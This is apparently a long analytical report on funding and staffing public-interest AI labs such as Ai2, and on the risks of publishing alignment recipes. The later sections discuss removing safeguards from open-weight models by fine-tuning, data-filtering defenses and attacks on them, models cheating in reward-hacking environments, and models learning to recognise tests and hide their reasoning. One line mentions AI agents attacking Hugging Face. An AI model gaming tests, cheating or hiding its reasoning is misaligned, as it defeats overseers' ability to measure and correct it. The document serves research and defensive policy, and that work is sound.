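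Files are otherwise easier to store than seeds. A gene bank can change a variety by regrowing its seed carelessly, but a file can be copied exactly, and ten universities could each keep a copy. The software a file depends on does change, however, so a training script from 2024 may not run on 2030 machines unless someone also saves the old software or keeps the script up to date.

Old seeds also tend to stay useful longer than old alignment recipes. The wild lettuce in the disputed patents became useful because breeders needed a resistance gene that cultivated lettuce lacked. An old recipe can serve as a research baseline or as evidence against a patent, but it is unlikely to solve a problem in a model several generations newer.

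## Paying for and staffing a public-interest AI lab

Licenses and archives can keep existing training recipes public, but producing new ones requires a lab that can pay for computing and keep people who know how to train models. Ai2 is the best case to study because it has probably released more complete recipes than any other nonprofit. In 2026 it lost its chief executive and much of its language model team, and its main funder may also have stopped giving it unrestricted funding.

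### Where Ai2's money comes from

For most of its history, Ai2 depended on the fortune of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started it in Seattle in 2014. His company Vulcan paid for it at first, and his estate took over after he died in 2018. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025.

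Ai2's largest outside award came in 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 puts Nvidia's share at $77 million, just over half. The government is contributing the remaining $75 million, which is only $15 million a year.

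The award is for open models that help scientists. In May 2026, Ai2 listed some of the research the award had supported, including models that interpret video, a more efficient language model design and better search agents. None of this was mainly about alignment. A lab with this kind of award can develop alignment techniques along the way, as Ai2 did when it built Tülu 3, but it can't simply move the money to alignment when a more urgent problem comes up.

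### The chief executive's exit

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that Ali Farhadi, chief executive since July 2023, would leave the next day. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he and Farhadi had been discussing the departure for about six months. Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, and Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the technology giants was the best use of donors' money.

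Hilf also said that Ai2 had full funding for all its 2026 plans and would continue its work on Olmo. He mentioned climate, conservation and health as other priorities.

Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two of its research leaders. The article also gave another reason for the departures. Unnamed people "with knowledge of the situation" said FFST was replacing its overall annual grant to Ai2 with a process in which Ai2 would have to propose projects. They expected the foundation to favor practical uses of AI over building open models.

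An FFST spokesperson responded on the record that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its program strategies, neither confirming nor denying the change. The spokesperson and the unnamed sources could both be right, because a foundation can support the same mission through a different kind of grant.

Hilf's public doubts about the cost of large models make the unnamed sources' account more believable but don't confirm it. Farhadi might also have left even if FFST had changed nothing, since Microsoft could offer him far more computing power. If the account is accurate, though, Ai2 has undergone the same change as the international crop centers, whose donors moved from core funding to projects, and it will find the upkeep of its old recipes harder to fund.

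### The loss of the Olmo team

GeekWire found that at least ten former Ai2 employees were working at Microsoft by May 2026. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". Ten people are only 5% of a staff of 200, but they included Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld and others from the core of the Olmo project. Microsoft confirmed that they had joined its Superintelligence team, where their work includes post-training.

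A few people matter so much partly because they recruit and organize the others. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that he joined Ai2 after meeting Soldaini at a conference in Hawaii in 2023. He then led the post-training work behind Tülu 3, sending 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at the institute and winning an internal award called "The Cat Herder". A lab that uses an open recipe from a project like that gets the code and data, but still needs someone who can get dozens of researchers to finish their parts on time.

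Lambert also thinks it often takes a year of building relationships and direction before a major success is possible. A post-training recipe stays current for about that long, so a lab that loses a project leader can miss a generation of methods even if it immediately finds an equally good replacement.

Ai2 kept or regained some of the expertise. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, came back as its research lead. Farhadi and the two research leaders who left with him, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, kept their professorships at the University of Washington, so they may still train students who go on to publish openly. Hajishirzi had been one of OMAI's principal investigators, but the award belongs to Ai2 and its partner universities, and the project continued without her.

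Finding a new chief executive was harder. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over temporarily, as he had in 2022, and the board was still searching in May. Hilf wanted someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, but acknowledged that few people have all three.

The institute has continued to release models. Olmo Hybrid, from early 2026, in some cases matched earlier models with about half as much training data. Olmicro and DR Tulu 2 followed around the end of November. Both are useful, but their models are far smaller than the largest Olmo 3, partly by design, and neither provides a complete recipe for a general assistant, as Tülu 3 did. Lambert writes that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3, though he praises what colleagues achieved in the spring of 2026.

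More money would help a lab keep its staff, but it might not be enough. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an American open model better than the leading Chinese ones. "It's not money, it's talent," he replied. He said that most of the best people work at four large companies and the rest are spread across a hundred startups.

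Those startups can also pay well. More than 40 new AI labs raised $40 billion over three years, according to Radical (2026), a venture capital firm with an interest in the sector. A nonprofit can't match that pay or offer shares that might make its employees rich. It can offer the freedom to publish, which attracts some researchers more than others.

### What $30 million a year can buy

Ai2 can't match the spending of frontier labs, and neither could its main funder, FFST. If FFST paid out 5% of its assets a year, roughly the minimum for a private foundation in the United States, it would have $155 million a year for everything it supports, including bioscience and the environment.

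Other sums look similarly small. Arcee, an American startup, says it spent $20 million in all to make four models. Current AI, a nonprofit that wants to build a free public alternative to the big companies' models, has $400 million in commitments from France, Google DeepMind, Salesforce and others, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By comparison, Anthropic was spending about $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

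| Sum | How long it would cover Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|
| Arcee's four models, $20 million | 4.4 hours |
| One year of OMAI, $30.4 million | 6.7 hours |
| 5% of FFST's assets, $155 million | 34 hours |
| Current AI's commitments, $400 million | 3.7 days |
| All of FFST's assets, $3.1 billion | 4 weeks |

No plausible donor could close this gap, so Hilf had good reason to doubt that a nonprofit should compete at the largest scale. But a public lab can do useful work without matching Anthropic.

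Arcee's small team built four models in six months for $20 million, which covered salaries, data and storage as well as compute, its leaders told Interconnects in early 2026. The largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The OMAI award would pay for seven such projects at $20 million each in five years, with some money left over.

An open recipe would probably cost more. Arcee released its models' weights and a technical report, but not everything another team would need to repeat the training. It also saved money by taking risks. For example, it trained with Muon, a fairly new method for adjusting a model's weights, mainly because the Chinese model Kimi had just been trained with it successfully. Lambert, who interviewed the team, said Ai2 would have wanted to run its own comparisons before making such a choice. Those comparisons cost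 money, but other labs can learn from them.

Post-training alone is cheaper. Before Arcee began training models from scratch, 64 Nvidia H100 chips were enough for its post-training work. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 64 of them for a year would cost about $1.4 million.

Suppose a lab has $30.4 million a year, the same as OMAI, and works only on post-training. It employs 40 people at an average cost of $400,000, which takes $16 million. It rents 512 GPUs all year for $11.2 million, which leaves $3.2 million for data, simulated environments and the use of other companies' models. The GPUs provide

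$$512\times 8{,}760\approx 4.5\text{ million GPU-hours}$$

That would be enough to repeat the final training of the 70B Tülu 3 model about 600 times, or the long reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 about 40 times. The lab could instead run about 45 of the largest experiments Lambert describes, at 100,000 GPU-hours each. It could study most of the alignment techniques in this field at moderate size and document the results properly, though its compute would fall far short of what a frontier lab uses for a final training run.

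The budget is sensitive to pay. If competition from companies raised the average cost of an employee to $600,000, salaries would take $24 million. If it still spent $3.2 million on data and services, the lab could rent only about 146 GPUs, over 70% fewer. It would then have to choose between hiring experienced people who couldn't run many experiments and hiring less experienced people with plenty of compute.

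### Other public-interest labs

Trillium Labs, which Lambert launched in October 2026, comes closest to this post-training lab. When he left Ai2, he wasn't sure he would manage to do anything that year about the gap in open recipes. Before the launch, Hugging Face's *Trillium Labs* page described it as a nonprofit and listed one team member and no models. Trillium is too new to judge by its output, and for now it depends heavily on Lambert's reputation, much as the Mexican wheat program depended on Norman Borlaug's leadership.

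EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for its 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022. EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023 with support from Hugging Face, Stability AI and other companies. Besides the Pile, it produced Pythia, a set of models with many intermediate checkpoints, and an evaluation program that many labs use. Its history shows that volunteers can build important shared tools with donated compute, but also that a donor's position can change quickly. About a year after EleutherAI became an institute, Stability AI was short of money and had lost its chief executive.

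Researchers at Marin, a project led from Stanford, describe experiments online before running them and post the results as they arrive, so outsiders can see the failures too. By the end of 2025, Marin had released base models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Google provided much of the computing power through a program that gives researchers access to its AI chips.

Switzerland's Apertus project comes closest to a national AI research station. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also wrote a charter of values to guide its answers to controversial questions. The universities said in 2025 that the wider research program behind Apertus had access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year on a public supercomputer. Renting 20 million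 GPU-hours at $2.50 each would cost $50 million, more than OMAI's annual funding. Because the government owns the machine, no chip company can withdraw it, though AI researchers have to share it with other scientists.

In September 2026, Mozilla and the Canadian research institute Mila announced software that would let a hospital or small business run open models on its own machines. Mozilla contributed the first $5 million, and the hardware company Hypertec promised $1 million for the first year. The Canadian government also announced its support. An earlier project of their partnership was to develop private memory for AI agents, according to Mila (2026). This work could help people use open models without sending their data to a large company, but it doesn't produce new training recipes. A funder that wants alignment techniques to stay public should therefore be careful about counting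 every open AI project toward that goal.

### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that an institution invests so that it can live on the returns. If a lab needs B dollars in its first year, its costs grow at a rate g and its investments earn r, it needs

$$E=\frac{B}{r-g}$$

If an endowment earns 5% a year after inflation and costs rise only with inflation, funding a budget of $30.4 million a year requires $608 million. If costs grow 2% faster than inflation, it requires just over $1 billion. If they grow 5% faster, no endowment is large enough to last forever. An endowment therefore suits a team that maintains recipes and tests other people's methods better than one that tries to keep up with frontier labs' use of compute.

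It also matters who holds the endowment. Ai2's main backer, FFST, has $3.1 billion, but FFST controls the money and can change what it pays for. If FFST gave Ai2 $608 million outright, about a fifth of FFST's assets, Ai2 could fund a $30.4 million program without submitting proposals. FFST would have less for its other causes and could no longer stop paying if the work became useless. The main threats to the lab would then be bad investments and an unaccountable board.

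### Core government grants

Public agricultural research in the United States developed with another kind of steady funding. The Hatch Act of 1887 gave each state $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station. Congress now provides about $265 million a year and divides most of it by a formula that includes each state's farm and rural population. States generally have to match the federal money they receive. A station can count on the money without writing a new proposal for each project, though it must submit a plan of work.

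Formula funding seems to have worked well for agricultural research. In a 2006 study, Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson found that it raised farm productivity more than competitive grants did. Steady funding suits breeding, but formula funding and grants also paid for different kinds of research, so the comparison doesn't prove that the form of funding made the difference.

If Congress gave 50 universities $5 million a year each for alignment research, each could rent 64 GPUs for $1.4 million and employ nine people at $400,000 each. Together the universities could test the same techniques on many different models, somewhat like the wheat nurseries, but no single university could produce a recipe on the scale of Olmo 3. The same $250 million could instead support eight labs with $30 million each. Congress has much less reason to fund every state for alignment research than for farming research,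 which has to account for differences in soil and climate. However, a program with money for every state would probably have more support in Congress.

Politics is the main threat to this kind of funding. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress approved a much smaller cut, but a lab waiting for that decision couldn't safely have promised anyone a five-year job. A government can also steer research toward national priorities. OMAI's supporters already describe it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, and a government with that aim might object to releasing a technique that is equally useful in China.

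### A levy on the industry

Australian grain farmers pay for much of their own research. They pay about 1% of the value of their sales to a research corporation, and the government adds up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. Because every grower has to pay, no one can leave the cost to others. This solves the problem the five AI labs faced in the earlier example.

An AI levy could be tiny. Nvidia's data-center business, which sells most of the chips for training and running AI models, had revenue of $107.6 billion from August to October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (2026). At that rate, a levy of one hundredth of 1% would raise

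$$4\times\$107.6\text{ billion}\times 0.0001\approx\$43\text{ million a year}$$

That would cover more than a year of OMAI. A 0.1% levy would raise about $430 million. The fund's income would fall if chip sales fell, so it would need a reserve. No single country could easily collect the levy on all of Nvidia's sales, because the company sells chips around the world.

The comparison with Australia is weaker on who controls the research. A typical grain farmer can't run a breeding program, and thousands of farmers have broadly similar interests. The main AI companies are few and do their own research, and a public lab may need to publish results that embarrass them. If the companies chose the board, they might favor studies that make their products easier to sell. A levy for alignment research would therefore need a board drawn mostly from outside the industry, though the companies paying it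 would surely ask for more influence.

### Donated compute and Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Donated chips let a small lab run experiments it could not otherwise afford, but the lab still needs money for salaries, and the chips become outdated. If Ai2's new cluster had a tenth of the compute that a leading lab uses for one stage of post-training in 2026, and the leading lab's use tripled every year, the cluster would have 1/810 of the compute used for that stage in 2030. A lab also builds its software around the chips it receives, which makes it harder to switch suppliers.

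Donors have their own reasons to give. Nvidia benefits from having many independent AI developers as customers, because a few huge customers would have more power to bargain or to design their own chips. Open models help keep the market diverse. Nvidia is therefore a more natural ally of public labs than a frontier lab is, but it might lose interest if its executives stop believing that the strategy works. That is a more obvious danger than interference in research, and nothing suggests that Nvidia has interfered with Ai2's work.

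That danger became much more real on November 12, 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang, who co-founded the company, had been the most powerful supporter of open models in the American industry. Nvidia appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Five days later Huang publicly offered to return, and the board refused the same day. *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts the directors did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Jones attributed the resignation to personal behavior that didn't meet the company's standards, so it had nothing to do with whether open models were a good investment.

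Lambert expects Nvidia to stop funding open models so generously. He thinks the company still has a financial interest in supporting them, but that its new leaders will concentrate on delivering chips and keeping customers. A *Financial Times* extract in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes similar fears among investors and executives. Elon Musk claimed that many of Nvidia's deals had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". These predictions come from people with interests of their own, and it is too early to know whether they are right.

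Ai2 is better protected than a startup with a verbal promise, because OMAI has a formal agreement with the NSF and the first Nvidia machines have been running since May. The greater risk comes when those machines need replacing. If half of the next award again depends on Nvidia and the company declines to contribute, the government would have to double its share or Ai2 would have to shrink the project.

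Nvidia may also buy Hugging Face, which stores most open recipes. The *Financial Times* listed the $12.9 billion purchase among four deals under discussion when Huang left. If it goes ahead, Nvidia will supply the leading public lab's chips, provide about half the money for the lab's largest award and own the site where most outsiders find the lab's work. If it doesn't, Hugging Face may need another buyer or source of income. Either outcome strengthens the case for keeping copies of the recipes elsewhere.

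### Money from frontier labs

Frontier labs and people who own shares in them have more money than almost any other possible donor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already contribute to the UK's Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind supports Current AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says it will fund both independent tests of AI models and foundational research on preventing safety problems.

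Company funding is welcome, but a lab that relies on it may hesitate to publish an unflattering result about the company that pays its staff. The lab could also drift toward questions the company likes, even if no one tells it to. A fund that combines several companies' money and lets independent experts choose the projects reduces both risks. Having the companies pay several years in advance helps even more, because they can't then respond to one bad report by withholding the next payment.

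Philanthropy can depend on the same companies less directly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) says in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large wave of money for AI safety depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares can give the most when share prices are high, but that is also when companies pay researchers the most, so each donated dollar buys less research. When share prices fall, researchers may become cheaper to hire, but donations shrink too.

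A lab can reduce these risks by matching each kind of money to a suitable cost. In the $30.4 million example, the 40 salaries most need secure funding. An endowment of $320 million would cover their $16 million at a 5% return, if pay rose only with inflation, and a core government grant could also cover them. The lab could then use less reliable money, such as donated chips or company contributions, for compute. If a donor left, the lab would have to run fewer experiments for a year or two, but it would keep the staff who knew which experiments to run.

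## When publishing an alignment recipe does harm

The sixth premise in the case for public-interest labs is that openness does more good than harm. Critics worry that published alignment methods speed up the race to build more powerful AI, help people who want models to behave badly, and spoil the tests researchers use to check models. How serious each worry is depends on what a lab publishes, since a paper on preference training carries different risks from a finished model.

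### Speeding up the race

The argument that alignment research speeds up the race has four steps:

1. An alignment technique makes models more useful, so companies earn more from them.
2. Publishing the technique lets more companies use it sooner.
3. Higher earnings attract investment, which brings dangerous capabilities closer.
4. The harm from having less time to prepare outweighs the benefit of better-behaved models.

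Alignment research often does advance AI capabilities. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* calls alignment a type of capability, because a very clever AI that doesn't do what you want is useless. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further, saying that advances in alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", the time left before very powerful AI arrives. Most alignment researchers still think the work is worth doing. In a survey of more than 100 of them, reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% rejected the claim that research with some chance of advancing capabilities should not be done. But they had all chosen alignment as a career, so they had a stake in the answer.

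The best-known dispute is over RLHF, the original form of preference training. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 and defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

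Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had brought $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's launch had brought very powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. RLHF would account for only part of either estimate.

RLHF probably made chatbots easier to sell, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released one model trained by imitation and another trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, instead cites people's preference for a small InstructGPT model over one more than 100 times its size. The essay says the larger model had already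 had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's summary calls it just GPT-3. If it was the original model, supervised training explains part of the preference. The essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, on the company's early chatbot Sparrow: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Keeping RLHF private would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI built ChatGPT from its own research. Geoffrey Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI before joining DeepMind, where he led the work on Sparrow, and Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. All three companies could therefore have had the method through their own researchers, without the published papers. Secrecy would mainly have delayed everyone else, including the Stanford group behind DPO and nonprofits such as Ai2.

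Training secrets don't seem to last long. DeepSeek described R1's training four months after OpenAI presented o1. Suppose a published technique makes a competitor's research 5% faster, and the competitor would otherwise have found it in four months. Publishing it then puts the competitor about six days ahead. If the secret would have lasted two years, the gain is about five weeks.

AI may shorten these periods further. Anthropic reports that alignment methods found by AI agents outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and that the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Competitors who can quickly rediscover a method gain less from its publication, but universities and small labs that couldn't have found it themselves gain as much as before.

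*What just happened?* gives a good reason to distrust such calculations. Alignment researchers at the leading companies often reasoned that someone else would do the work anyway, but that other person was often also an alignment researcher. The essay also rejects Christiano's claim that holding RLHF back would have led to faster, more abrupt progress later, because its author thinks earlier work usually lets people do more later.

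Before publishing, a public lab can at least measure the effect by training a model with and without the new material and reporting the changes in safety and other abilities. Tülu 3's safety data would be an easy case because it barely affects the model's other scores, while a better method for reinforcement learning would be a harder one. But a public lab a year behind the leading companies has little to teach them about reinforcement learning, so publishing the method would mostly help the companies trying to catch up.

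### Helping people with other aims

Alignment methods can train a model to serve bad aims as well as good ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call them "purpose-agnostic tools" and worry mainly about governments and AI companies that use them for censorship or manipulation. This risk counts against publishing a recipe only if those governments or companies couldn't get the method elsewhere and could use it once they had it.

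Governments and large companies already have the methods that a nonprofit's alignment recipe would give them. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Elon Musk's xAI apparently shifted the politics of its model Grok just by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. Small groups would gain more from a free recipe, but they also need a model, computing power and suitable data.

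Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors, so that outsiders can learn what a model has been trained to suppress. They don't want alignment research to stop.

Releasing weights is riskier than releasing a method, because it supplies a working model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone can modify an open-weight model and that its developer can't monitor its use or recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no way to recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than 3 million downloads a month.

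A published method is as hard to withdraw as released weights, but it has no effect until someone uses it to train a model. It also gives an attacker little help in removing safeguards, since people have already removed them from thousands of open models by fine-tuning. A fully open release such as Olmo 3 carries the risks of publishing both the weights and the method. If a lab is worried about a particular model, it can publish the method and the test results but withhold the weights.

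### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards that developers add in post-training are easy to remove. Casper and colleagues report that the best ones fail after several hundred steps of training designed to undo them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They studied biology that could be used in weapons, and measured the model's knowledge of it with fairly harmless questions on related topics.

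Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms on a list and passed the 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI model trained on about 198,000 labeled examples then classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the main model. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered text and some with unfiltered text. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged.

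The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses could. That attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the cost of computing wouldn't stop a determined attacker. The difficulty of finding good material might, since the attack used documents from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

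The filtered models could still use an answer when the team supplied a passage containing it, and a search tool would let them do the same. Adding a second defense helped, but no model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Filtering also seems to work for specialized knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The experiments used small models without chat training, and Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

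Filtering could therefore make it safer for a public lab to release a base model, but it can't replace alignment training, which mostly concerns tendencies.

More research of this kind may follow. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for customizing models. Suggested topics include filters for hazardous data, safeguards that survive further training, and ways to improve cyber defense more than attack. The announcement also invites work on reward hacking, on narrow training that changes a model's wider behavior, and on how much risk a new model adds beyond that of models already available. It names no winners. The credits also bring researchers onto the company's own platform.

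### When tests become training data

A published test can end up in later models' training data. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* extends this worry to safety papers in general, because a model trained on descriptions of how researchers test and monitor AI may become better at recognizing tests and hiding its reasoning.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of unfamiliar scenarios. The model is tested on 200 scenarios, but 60 of them have leaked, and it has learned to behave well in those. It will misbehave in about 28 of the other 140, so its measured rate of misbehavior will be about 14%, even though it is no safer in new situations.

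But outsiders can't check a secret test for flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public biology test they were using, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. If the test had been private, its owners might never have noticed the flaw.

The case for keeping safety papers secret is weaker. Developers could remove them from training data with a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, while secrecy would stop other researchers from building on them.

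### Choosing what to release

US policymakers debated a ban in 2026 but chose not to impose one, according to Mozilla, so American developers still largely decide for themselves how open to be. They have four main options.

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Supporters or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can check the work and build on it | The lab can't take it back | Lambert |
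| Delayed release | Defenders and testers get time to prepare | The recipe becomes dated | Thinking Machines, for weights |
| Vetted researchers only | Fewer people can misuse or leak the material | Unknown researchers may have trouble getting in | The makers of the biology test, for some of their data |
| Method without data | Others can learn the technique without the riskiest material | Nobody can repeat the work exactly | O'Brien and colleagues |

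Lambert favors full release because he thinks openness helps both safety and long-term innovation. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends that governments publish the code, training procedures and evaluations behind their alignment methods while keeping other advances private. The two would be hard to separate because some methods, such as RLHF, both align models and make them more capable.

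Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes releasing models in stages. People who defend computer systems would get early access, vetted safety researchers could examine the model's internals, and the public would get monitored access. The company would release the weights only if the evidence from those stages supported it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also favors stricter conditions for more capable models.

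Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. Four outside organizations tested the models, and the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither model was likely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing a model with those already available is a reasonable standard for one release, but it lets the least careful developer set the acceptable level of risk for everyone else.

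Staged release works well for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw access, but less well for a method, which nobody can take back once researchers know it.

For a preference-training recipe like Tülu 3's, immediate full release is usually best. Leading companies already have stronger methods, and a six-month delay could use up half the recipe's useful life. The main exception is preference pairs about dangerous requests, because the rejected answer may contain the information the model should withhold. A lab could delete those answers or share them only with vetted researchers.

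Reward-hacking environments, which give a model chances to cheat, are useful for training and testing. A lab with 400 of them could publish 300 along with its code and keep 100 for tests, including some with a different design. If a model then cheated in 2% of the public environments and 20% of the private ones, it would have learned to avoid cheating in familiar environments without becoming much more honest. Publishing the 300 would also let outsiders look for flaws in them.

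A lab should keep a held-out evaluation private while it is in use. The lab can still publish its method, scoring code, results and a few sample questions, and ask an independent body such as the UK AI Security Institute to check the rest. If the lab replaced the questions every year and published the old ones, outsiders could check past scores without spoiling the current test.
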